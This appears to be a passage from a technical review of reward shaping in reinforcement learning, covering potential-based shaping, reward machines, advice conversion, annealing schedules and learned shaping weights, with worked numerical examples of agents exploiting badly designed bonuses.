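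The repair is to add a flag m to the state, equal to 0 before the robot receives the bonus and 1 after. This is a simple case of state augmentation. The robot then keeps separate estimates for the two situations and learns that stepping back is worth only 17.91 once m = 1.

To give a bonus only once, the program that calculates the reward must record whether the agent has already earned it, but the agent may not have access to that record. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the reward functions written by language models can store information between steps, so they can give one-time bonuses. The agent observes only a 7-by-7 view of the grid, which does not include the stored information. Sometimes the agent can still tell from the view that it has earned a bonus, as when a door it was rewarded for opening is visibly open.

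Flags also give the agent more states to learn about. Ten milestones that the agent can reach in any order have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of flags. If the order is fixed, a counter with 11 values is enough.

### The exact potential-based version

With the flag in the state, the designer can turn the bonus into potential-based shaping by setting Φ = c·m, where c is the size of the bonus. The formula γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) then gives three kinds of payment:

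- On first reaching the milestone, the agent earns γc.
- On each later step, it loses (1 − γ)c.
- On the step that ends the episode, where the potential returns to 0, it loses c.

The bonus is offset by a small penalty on every later step and a larger one at the end. Suppose c = 1 and the robot reaches the door ten steps after entering the checkpoint. It gains 0.99 on entering, loses 0.01 on each of the next nine steps, and loses 1 at the door. Discounted to the time of the bonus, the nine small penalties total 0.086 and the final one is worth 0.904, so together they cancel the 0.99. If the robot never finishes, it avoids the final penalty, but the small penalties continue forever and their discounted total is also 0.99. Without discounting, there are no small penalties, only the bonus and an equal penalty at the end.

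A plain one-shot bonus omits the charges and the repayment. Wang and colleagues point out that it stops the agent from collecting the bonus repeatedly but can still change which trajectories the agent prefers. Suppose the door is ten steps from the start and the checkpoint lies on a detour. A robot taking the detour would reach the checkpoint on step 5 and the door on step 14.

| Behaviour | Base reward | Bonus of 1 on every visit | One-shot bonus of 1 | Potential-based version |
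|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the door | 18.27 | 18.27 | 18.27 | 18.27 |
| Visit the checkpoint, then go to the door | 17.55 | 18.51 | 18.51 | 17.55 |
| Step on and off the checkpoint forever | 0 | 48.27 | 0.96 | 0 |

The one-shot bonus removes the incentive to farm, but the robot still does better by taking the detour, as it would with any one-shot bonus above about 0.75.

One-shot bonuses can do only limited harm. If they add up to at most B in an episode, they raise each policy's return by between 0 and B. Under the base reward, a policy that is best with the bonuses is therefore at most B worse than the best policy. In the example, B is 1 and the robot loses 0.72. A designer who can tolerate a detour but not a failure can use the same argument to limit the bonuses. If finishing is worth 18.27 and every failure is worth 0 or less, one-shot bonuses that total less than 18.27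 cannot make failing the best policy.

### Paying for a new best distance

A designer can reward the agent only when it gets closer to the goal than ever before in the episode. If b is the shortest distance reached so far and b′ is the updated shortest distance after the next step, the reward is b − b′. The agent earns nothing for covering the same ground twice, so its total bonus, without discounting, can't exceed the starting distance.

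Rewarding only new best distances, unlike a symmetric distance reward, does not penalise the agent for moving away from the goal. Hao left retreat unpenalised on the robot arm to allow detours, and this reward would also allow them, but without letting the agent gain from loops. The state has to include b, the best distance so far, because two agents in the same place earn different rewards if one has already been closer to the goal.

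The reward can still send an agent the wrong way first. In an earlier example, an agent starts 10 metres from a goal worth 10, and a wall blocks the direct path one metre before the goal. The route around it takes 60 steps, beginning with 25 steps away from the goal. One agent in the table walks nine steps to the wall, returns to the start, and then goes around.

| Policy, with γ = 0.99 | Base reward | Plus 1 per metre of new best distance | Plus potential-based version |
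|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the wall and stay | 0 | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| Go around at once | 5.5 | 11.3 | 15.5 |
| Walk to the wall, return, then go around | 4.6 | 13.7 | 14.6 |

With the plain reward, the agent earns the most by visiting the wall before going around it. It collects the reward for nine metres of progress early, when discounting has hardly reduced it, and reaches the goal 18 steps late.

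The potential-based version uses Φ = −b, which gives

F = b − γb′ = (b − b′) + (1 − γ)b′.

The first part is the plain reward for a new best distance. The second is a small reward on every step, proportional to the best distance so far. An agent that rushes to the wall earns the first part sooner but gets less from the second part on each later step, and the two effects cancel. Every policy gains 10, so going around at once is the best policy again.

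### The ordered flags

In their 1999 paper, Ng and colleagues gave methods for building potentials from subgoals as well as distances. In one experiment, an agent on a grid had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. Each step gave a reward of −1, with no discounting. The best move in a given cell depends on which flag comes next, so the state had to record the flags already collected, even without shaping.

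Their first potential was

Φ₀ = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t,

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. The formula divides the trip into five equal parts, and the 0.5 fits an agent that is, on average, halfway through the current part.

If t is a fixed number, such as 20, the potential is −18 at the start, −14 after the first flag, then −10, −6 and −2. Each flag earns the agent 4, and reaching the goal, where the potential is 0, earns 2. An agent can collect each flag only once, so these are one-shot bonuses. They are also exactly potential-based, because every agent that finishes collects the same 18. Ng and colleagues compared this potential with no shaping and with a more finely tuned estimate, and their experiments support using potentials as a practical guide to useful shaping rewards.

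### Reward machines

Designers need a systematic way to add memory when a task has many milestones, conditions and possible orders. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes the reward with a finite-state machine, a small diagram of states and arrows. The machine starts in one state and follows an arrow whenever a listed event occurs in the environment. Its current state determines which rewards the agent can earn.

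In their example, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee yet" state and moves to a second state when the agent gets coffee. In that second state, reaching the office earns 1 and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. The agent bases its decisions on both its position and the machine's state, which together make the problem an ordinary Markov decision process again. A one-shot bonus is a machine with two states, "not yet earned" and "earned".

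The machine has a finite number of states, so it can't express a reward that requires counting without limit, such as one that depends on how many times the agent has visited a room. A designer could still reward the first three visits by using four states.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also derive potentials from the machine. They treat it as a small task in which the agent can choose any arrow, and use value iteration to calculate the best return from each machine state. With γ = 0.9, the coffee machine's values are 0.9 before the agent has coffee and 1 afterwards. With these values as potentials, fetching the coffee earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. A step that triggers no event earns −0.09 before the agent has coffee and −0.1 afterwards. The agent therefore loses less by reaching the next milestone quickly, but the potentials don't help it find the coffee, because the machine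 doesn't record how far away the coffee is.

Extra memory normally gives the agent more to learn, but a known machine can reduce the experience it needs. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a method that, after each real step, calculates the reward and next machine state that would have followed from every possible machine state, and trains on all of them. If the agent wanders into the office without coffee, it still learns how to get to the office once it has some. They prove that this method finds an optimal policy with tabular Q-learning, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

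A bonus for reaching the next milestone can mislead an agent. Another of their methods trains a separate sub-policy for each arrow in the machine, with an extra reward for following that arrow. Each sub-policy reaches its own milestone as fast as possible, regardless of what comes next. In the office, the agent goes to the nearest coffee station even though another makes the whole trip shorter. Toro Icarte and colleagues report that this method learns good policies quickly but can settle on a suboptimal one.

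### Converting advice automatically

Designing a potential by hand can be difficult, especially when the advice concerns actions. Suppose an expert wants to encourage action a in state s and sets Φ(s, a) = 1, with 0 everywhere else. Without discounting, the agent's shaping reward for taking that action is 0 − 1 = −1, which discourages the action the expert recommends. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tried to solve this in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015) by letting the expert write any reward and having the program find a potential for it.

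If the expert's reward is R†, the program learns a potential that satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a), so the shaping reward matches the expert's advice on average. The potential starts at 0 and changes while the agent learns. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that this starting value was enough to leave the best policy unchanged.

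In a test of the method on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, the expert gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down. When this reward was added directly, the agent found a loop that kept earning it and took longer and longer to reach the goal. With the converted reward, the agent learned faster than one without shaping.

There is reason to doubt the claim, however. If the converted reward matches the expert's on average, a loop that was worth repeating under the expert's reward should still be worth repeating after conversion. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identifies the error in the proof. From any time t onward, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s, a), using the potential's value at time t. An ordinary potential depends only on the state, so this total is the same for every available action.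 Here the potential also depends on the action, so the total can change which action the agent chooses.

Harutyunyan and colleagues had used the potential's starting value, 0, for every step, but that value is correct only for the first state and action. As the agent learns, −Φ(s, a) comes to equal the total advice reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. An agent that maximises its shaped return therefore still favours actions that lead to more advice rewards, as if the designer had added the advice directly.

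Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the flaw on a two-by-two grid. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, the discount factor was 0.3, and a deliberately bad expert gave 1 for moves away from the goal. Suppose the start and goal are in opposite corners, and the agent is in a cell next to the goal. Finishing earns 1, while repeatedly moving back to the start and returning earns a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 1.10 from the expert. In the experiment, agents with the converted reward did not converge to the best policy, even when they explored more at the beginning. The 2015 experiments did not reveal this flaw because they used only helpful advice.

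The proof also suggests adding the current Φ(s, a) back to each action's value when the agent chooses. With this correction, the agents found the best policy despite the bad expert. But when the expert gave good advice, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. This happens because the potential keeps becoming more negative as the program learns from positive advice. The agent therefore adds back a larger negative number than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, which discourages the recommended actions. Behboudian and colleagues proposed a different method that gradually removes the influence of the advice.

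### Repaying the bonus later

Exploration bonuses are harder to convert because they can depend on the agent's whole episode, or even its whole training history. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that gives the agent these bonuses as usual, then subtracts them all on the last step of the episode. Each deduction is larger than the original bonus to offset discounting. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 received ten steps before the last step requires a deduction of 1/0.99¹⁰, or about 1.11.

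Under the flag-based potential, the agent receives a penalty on every step and loses the original bonus at the end. Here there are no per-step penalties, but the final deduction grows the longer the episode continues. In both cases, the discounted total of the bonus and all deductions is zero.

At any point in the episode, future bonuses and their deductions cancel, leaving only the deductions still to come for earlier bonuses. The agent's next action cannot change those remaining deductions, so they do not affect which action is best. The proof requires that a bonus never depend on later actions. Most exploration bonuses meet this condition, but "empowerment", which rewards the agent for reaching states where its future actions have more influence, generally does not.

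The final deduction can be very large. In an episode of 640 steps with γ = 0.99, a bonus from the first step adds about 600 times its own value to the deduction. Exploration bonuses are usually positive, so the last step tends to have a large negative reward, and the agent may at first learn to avoid the states where episodes end, which in many tasks include the goal. A normalised version of the method reduces this problem by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus, so that the adjusted bonuses and the final deduction both average about zero.

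In a later paper, Forbes and colleagues generalise the method by letting the designer choose when the agent repays each bonus. If it repays after D steps, its shaping reward on most steps is

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋D/γᴰ,

where Fₜ is the original bonus. It repays any remaining bonuses on the last step. A delay of zero cancels every bonus immediately, while a delay as long as the episode gives the original method. They also prove that every potential-based reward that meets their condition for preserving the best policies is equivalent to some repayment schedule of this general kind.

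They tested the schedules on the key-and-door task that Wang and colleagues also used, with a goal worth 1 and a limit of 640 steps. The exploration bonus was α/n, where n is the number of visits the agent has made in that episode to the same cell with or without the key. This bonus can give the agent a reason to delay reaching the goal. If the goal is one step away, waiting for one step reduces the goal's discounted value by 1 − γ and adds a bonus of α/(n + 1). With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting is better until the agent has visited the cell four times, when the two amounts are equal. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, waiting is never better.

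The results fit this arithmetic. In the second setting, agents trained with the plain bonus took an average of 37.3 steps to finish, and agents trained without it took 35.9. The table gives the results for the first setting, where the bonus was more exploitable.

| Reward, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995 | Training steps to converge | Average episode length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Did not converge | 634.8 |
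| Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | Did not converge | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| Repaid after 1 step, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

The guarantee did not ensure that the agent learned. When the method subtracted the plain bonuses at the end of the episode, almost every episode ran out of time, although finishing quickly was still the best policy. The exploitable bonus at least led the agent to the goal. Subtracting each bonus ten steps after the agent received it gave both fast learning and short episodes. The reported spread is across 16 parallel processes, which seem to belong to a single training run for each method, so small differences between methods mean little.

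The conversion can also slow learning when the original bonus does no harm. With γ = 0.99, the agent converged in 1.46 million steps using the plain bonus, and in 1.67 million using the normalised bonus with repayment at the end. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in an easier task, the agent may learn before it has solved the task that the bonuses bring no lasting gain, and so stop following them too soon.

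The 2024 paper that introduced repayment at the end also tested it on a grid with a cliff, using a bonus based on how poorly a neural network predicts features of each state. The plain bonus distracted the agent so much that it never reached the goal, and repayment without normalisation failed too. The normalised version did as well as training with no bonus. On a longer grid, 50 cells wide, the normalised version scored significantly better than no bonus, but no method learned a stable policy in the time available.

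### Learning a correction from preferences

All these conversions assume that the base reward R is correct. A designer who is unsure can instead use the repair method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed in October 2025, which adds a correction g learned from preferences. The designer retrains the policy and updates g over several rounds.

The preferences alone don't determine the correction g. In an earlier example, a robot that earned 0.3 per move had a return of 30.00 for circling and 13.72 for walking to a door. To make walking the higher-return behavior, g has to raise its return relative to circling by more than 16.28. It could do this by raising the return for walking, lowering the return for circling, or both.

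Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues guide the choice of g with two penalties on its size. When the original reward already ranks a pair of episodes correctly, the first penalty discourages changing the reward for either episode. When it ranks the pair wrongly, the second discourages changing the reward for the preferred episode, so the correction mostly lowers the reward for the other one. Both penalties shrink over successive rounds so that g can also correct other kinds of error. A standard preference-learning method without these penalties gave worse and less stable results in all four test environments.

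The correction depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Unless the state includes a flag for whether the robot has already visited a checkpoint, the correction cannot be trained to reward only the first visit, because the first and second entries give it the same inputs. It could still remove the gain from repeated visits by penalizing the robot for stepping back off the checkpoint.

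The guarantee also differs from that of potential-based shaping. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. The proof assumes that the preferences contain no errors, that they reflect how far each episode falls short of the best possible behaviour, and that the corrected reward fits all of them. The trained policy may still be far from the best one if the reference policy is poor.

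The trained policies outperformed their reference policies in all four environments: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a small gardening task. In the gardening task, the agent has to water tomatoes, but under the original reward they all count as watered when it visits a sprinkler. The method performed at least as well as every alternative, with three training runs per environment, and still did when the reference policy was random. However, a computer program generated the preferences from the true reward, so the experiments did not test how well the method works with human judgements.

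Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also continued training on the repaired rewards for longer than they had while learning the corrections. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

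## Does phasing shaping terms in or out give the original task back?

A designer can change a shaping term's weight during training instead of rebuilding the term. The agent then trains on R + w(t)F, where w is the weight and t is the amount of training so far. Designers use this practice, called annealing, for two purposes.

A designer who adds a bonus to help a beginner fades it out by lowering its weight w from 1 to 0. Phasing in a penalty that belongs to the task is mathematically equivalent. For example, a designer whose robot must not waste energy might start with a small energy penalty and raise it to full strength, so the lenient reward at the start is the distortion. If the base reward R is a reward S minus a penalty P, then training on S − kP is the same as training on R + (1 − k)P. The shaping term (1 − k)P cancels part of the penalty, and the designer fades it out by raising k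 to 1.

Once w reaches 0, the agent trains on R alone, so the original optimal policies are optimal again. But the agent still has the policy and value estimates it learned under the shaped reward, and it may never have the experience that would correct them.

### A fade that works and one that fails

The robot starts 20 steps from a door worth 10 and earns 0.3 for every move, with γ = 0.99. If that per-move bonus is multiplied by a weight w, circling forever is worth 30w and walking to the door is worth 8.26 + 5.46w, so walking is better once w falls below about 0.34. Suppose two robots train on the same schedule for w. Both soon learn to circle, but one reached the door several times during its early random exploration and the other never did.

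| Weight w | Circling forever | Walking to the door | Robot that has reached the door | Robot that has never reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 13.7 | Circles | Circles |
| 0.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | Circles | Circles |
| 0.3 | 9.0 | 9.9 | Walks to the door | Circles |
| 0 | 0 | 8.3 | Walks to the door | Has no reason to change |

The table assumes that the first robot's estimates are accurate at every weight. In practice, its estimate for walking to the door may still be the 13.7 it learned at the start. The outdated estimate does no lasting harm here, because the robot would try the door when w falls to about 0.46, find that walking earns less than expected, and return to circling until w is below 0.34.

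The second robot earned the same bonus for every move, wherever it went, so the bonus never guided it to the door. After the fade, it can find the door only by chance. If that happens in one episode out of 1,000, a final phase of 500 episodes gives the robot a 39% chance of reaching the door at least once. With 3,000 episodes, the chance is 95%. One success may not change the policy, so the designer should allow for many more episodes than the first discovery takes.

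The designer could instead start the fade only once the robot succeeds often enough. Rudin and colleagues similarly switched off a bonus for approaching the target once their robot was earning half the maximum main reward. With an exploitable bonus, however, this rule can prevent the fade from ever beginning, as happens with the second robot, which never reaches the door. The designer could start some episodes close to the door, so that the robot learns the value of reaching it before the bonus disappears. Starting with w below 0.34 would also remove the exploit, although the robot could still get stuck circling before it found the door.

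### Value estimates that lag behind the reward

Even a robot that knows about the door can keep circling for a long time after the bonus ends. Suppose the designer removes the bonus all at once. After each step, the robot moves its estimate for the current state 10% of the way towards the reward it received plus 0.99 times its estimate for the next state. The reward on the circle is now 0, but the estimate for the next state is still 30, so the first correction only lowers the current state's estimate from 30 to 29.97. Each visit lowers the estimate by 0.1%, so the robot has to visit every state on the circle about 1,290 times before the estimated value of circling falls below 8.26, the value of walking to the door.

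A slower fade gives the estimates time to adjust. Algorithms that reuse stored experience adjust with a further delay, because the stored rewards may include the bonus at its old weight. If the program stores R and F separately, it can recalculate R + wF with the current weight each time it reuses an experience.

With potential-based shaping, the designer can preserve the best policies throughout the fade. Bahrpeyma explains that the weight has to be part of the potential, which gives

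F = γw(k+1)Φ(s′) − w(k)Φ(s),

where k counts steps. The sum over an episode telescopes as before, leaving only −w(0)Φ(s₀) if the final potential is 0. If the designer multiplies the usual formula by w(k) instead, a remainder of γ[w(k) − w(k+1)]Φ(s′) is left on each step. This remainder is zero when the weight changes only between episodes. It is also tiny in a slow fade. If w falls from 1 to 0 over a million steps and Φ is never above 100, the remainders add at most about 0.01 to the return at γ = 0.99. But if w drops from 1 to 0 in the middle of an episode, the remainder on that one step can be as large as 99.

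The guarantee comes from a 2012 theorem by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko. It assumes that R and the transition rules stay the same, that the potentials are bounded in tasks that never end, and that the final potential in an episode doesn't depend on the agent's last action. Each potential must also be available when the program calculates the reward. Bahrpeyma points out that the theorem doesn't cover neural networks learning from changing rewards. If the program updates Φ(s′) in a stored reward but leaves Φ(s) unchanged, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both gives a valid potential-based reward for that moment, but the network is then learning a series of slightly different problems.

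When the potential comes from the agent's own estimates, shaping can work best at settings far outside the range where learning is proven to converge. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) sets the potential to η times the agent's current estimate of each state's value, so every update to the estimates also changes the reward. For agents that keep their estimates in a table, the paper proves that learning converges if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. In tests on 40 Atari games, the best overall results came at η ≈ 2.

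The proof requires |η| + γ|1 + η| to be below 1, because this sum limits how much of an error can remain after each update. At η = 2 and γ = 0.99, the sum is 4.97. Errors don't necessarily grow fivefold, but only the experiments support using such a large η.

### Advice that stays out of the reward

Behboudian and colleagues avoid the lag by never adding the advice to the reward. Their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps two separate estimates for each action. The first, Q, is the return the agent expects from the base reward alone. The second, which we can call A, is the total advice reward it expects. When the agent isn't exploring at random, it picks the action with the highest value of

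Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so the advice has no influence after C episodes. With this method, the circling robot's Q estimate for circling would never have been 30, and it would not need 1,290 visits to correct its estimates. But if the robot had never reached the door, its estimate for walking there would also be 0. Like learning without advice, the method finds the best policy only if the agent keeps trying all the actions often enough.

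On the two-by-two grid, a bad expert rewards moves away from the goal. When the agent is next to the goal, finishing is worth 1. Stepping back and finishing later is worth 0.09 under the base reward, because γ is 0.3, but stepping back repeatedly also collects about 1.10 in advice. With the advice at full weight (ξ = 1), stepping back is worth about 1.19, so the agent prefers it to finishing. At ξ = 0.8, stepping back is worth only about 0.97, so the agent finishes. With C = 5, ξ reaches 0.8 in the second episode, and with C = 50 in the eleventh.

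In the experiments, agents using PIES found the best policy on this grid despite the bad advice. Behboudian and colleagues tried four values of C and report the best for each kind of advice, 5 for the bad expert and 50 for a good one. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose C this way, and risks wasting good advice with too small a value or prolonging the effect of bad advice with too large a one.

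They also tested the method with good advice on a 20-by-20 grid and on cart-pole, where a moving cart must balance a pole. In both, the agents learned faster than agents without advice and agents using the corrected version of Harutyunyan and colleagues' converted advice. They didn't test bad advice on these larger tasks, where an agent might take much longer to find the goal after the advice had been phased out. They also didn't compare PIES with a fixed potential function, such as one based on distance to the goal. A fixed potential doesn't need to be phased out because it never changes the best policy, but the designer must be able to write one, whereas PIES accepts advice in any form.

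### Penalties that grow during training

Walking robots have the opposite problem. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained controllers in simulation for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. With low penalties on joint torque and speed, the robot moved unnaturally. High penalties made it stand still, because standing scored better than similar behaviors.

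They therefore multiplied all the penalties by a factor k, except the one for failing at the task itself, such as not following the commanded velocity. They set k to 0.3 at the start and updated it after each training iteration by the rule

k ← k^0.997.

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power slightly below 1 makes it slightly larger, so k rises towards 1 without reaching it. The table shows this schedule for the robot that earns 100 points for crossing a beam and loses 20 points per attempt when the penalties have full weight. The last column gives the success rate at which trying is worth as much as standing still.

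| Training iteration | Penalty factor k | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.41 | 8% |
| 300 | 0.61 | 12% |
| 500 | 0.76 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 19% |

The beginner on the beam succeeds 5% of the time, so even a starting factor of 0.3 would be slightly too high. Hwangbo and colleagues recommend choosing the starting value by checking whether the robot tends to stand still during the first hundred iterations. After that, the robot has to improve faster than the break-even rate rises. The schedule depends only on the iteration count, so a robot that learns slowly faces the same penalties as one that learns quickly.

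They chose the exponent so that k would reach at least about 0.9 by the end of training, which takes about 810 iterations with their values. If training stopped there, the robot would never have trained with the penalties above about 90% of their full weight, so the designer should still score it with the penalties at full weight.

On the real robot, the trained controller followed random commands with an average velocity error of 0.143 metres per second, compared with 0.231 for the best earlier controller, and it used less torque. But this result depends on the whole system, including a neural network that models the robot's motors, and Hwangbo and colleagues do not report a comparison with and without the schedule. The later experiments on the Solo12 robot, which included that comparison, are better evidence that a schedule helps.

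Some recent designers start the penalties at zero and raise them only as the robot improves. In *GeCCo*, Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a newer version of ANYmal to place its feet on a sequence of targets. The penalties for stepping in the wrong place, or for lifting a foot that should stay put, begin at zero and grow with a difficulty level. The level rises if the robot completes at least ten stages of the sequence in an episode and falls if it completes fewer than five, so the penalties shrink again when the robot struggles. The robot also earns a bonus for staying alive, but it can't collect this for long by standing still, because the episode ends after eight seconds without progress.

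Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Shape Your Body*, trained a single controller for up to 50 different legged robots. They give the full rewards for following commands from the start, but multiply all 19 penalties by a coefficient that rises from 0 to 1 as performance improves. If the total reward on a step is negative, they set it to zero, so a robot can't gain by falling over to escape the penalties. They also give the current coefficient to the network that estimates future rewards. This helps its estimates keep up with the changing penalties, because the network can learn that the same posture has a different value when the penalties are higher.

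A schedule based on performance can stall if the robot never becomes good enough to trigger higher penalties. The final robot may then perform well only because it trained on an easier task, so designers should report the final penalty coefficient along with the robot's score. It is also hard to tell how much these schedules contribute, because in both projects the same measure of progress controls other kinds of difficulty, such as the terrain or the variety of robot bodies, and neither paper tests the penalty schedule separately.

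### Learning the weight from the base reward

Instead of choosing a schedule, a designer can let a program learn how much each shaping reward should count. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, train the agent on

R(s, a) + z(s, a)F(s, a),

where z is a learned weight that can differ between states and actions. The program alternates between two tasks. It improves the policy under this combined reward, then adjusts z so that the resulting policy earns more under R alone. If F is harmful, z can shrink to zero or even become negative, which turns a misleading penalty into a useful bonus.

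To adjust z, the program has to estimate how a change in the weights would change the policy, and through it the return under R. Hu and colleagues prove a formula for this gradient, assuming that the policy changes smoothly with the weights. The program can't calculate the gradient exactly, so they propose three approximations. One counts only the weights' effect on the most recent policy update.

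They tested their three methods on cart-pole with up to 200 steps per episode. The base reward was −1 for letting the pole fall, and a deliberately bad shaping reward subtracted 0.1 whenever the agent pushed in the direction that reduced the pole's lean. When they added this shaping reward without learning a weight for it, the agent kept dropping the pole early throughout training. In the version with continuous pushes, two of the three methods learned to balance the pole for about 180 steps, close to what the agent achieved without shaping, and the third reached about 130. The learned weights were negative, which turned the penalty for reducing the lean into a reward.

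A single learned weight for all states did better than the more complicated methods in that test, where F was harmful everywhere, and also when F was helpful everywhere. The separate weights had an advantage only when F was helpful if the pole leaned one way and harmful if it leaned the other.

The method also needs some reward from the base task to learn from. Every term in the gradient formula contains the value of an action under R. For the robot that has never reached the door, this value is 0 for every action, so the gradient is 0 and the weights don't change. Cart-pole doesn't have this problem because an untrained policy drops the pole in almost every episode.

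Ties between policies under the combined reward are another difficulty. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the problem of choosing the best shaping reward is well defined only if the agent's best policy is unique or all its best policies score the same on the true task. At a weight of about 0.34, circling and walking to the door are equally good under R + wF, but under R alone circling is worth 0 and walking to the door is worth 8.26. This weight has no single score, because the score depends on which policy the agent learns.

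Hu and colleagues do not prove that their method recovers the best policy under the original reward R. Bahrpeyma reviews six similar methods, which adjust an added reward according to measured performance. None has a proof that the original best policies stay best throughout training or that the agent eventually returns to them, though one has a proof that learning converges under certain assumptions. Six other methods in the review derive the added reward from the agent's experience, mostly through potentials. These do preserve the best policies exactly, although the proofs do not guarantee that a neural network will learn them.
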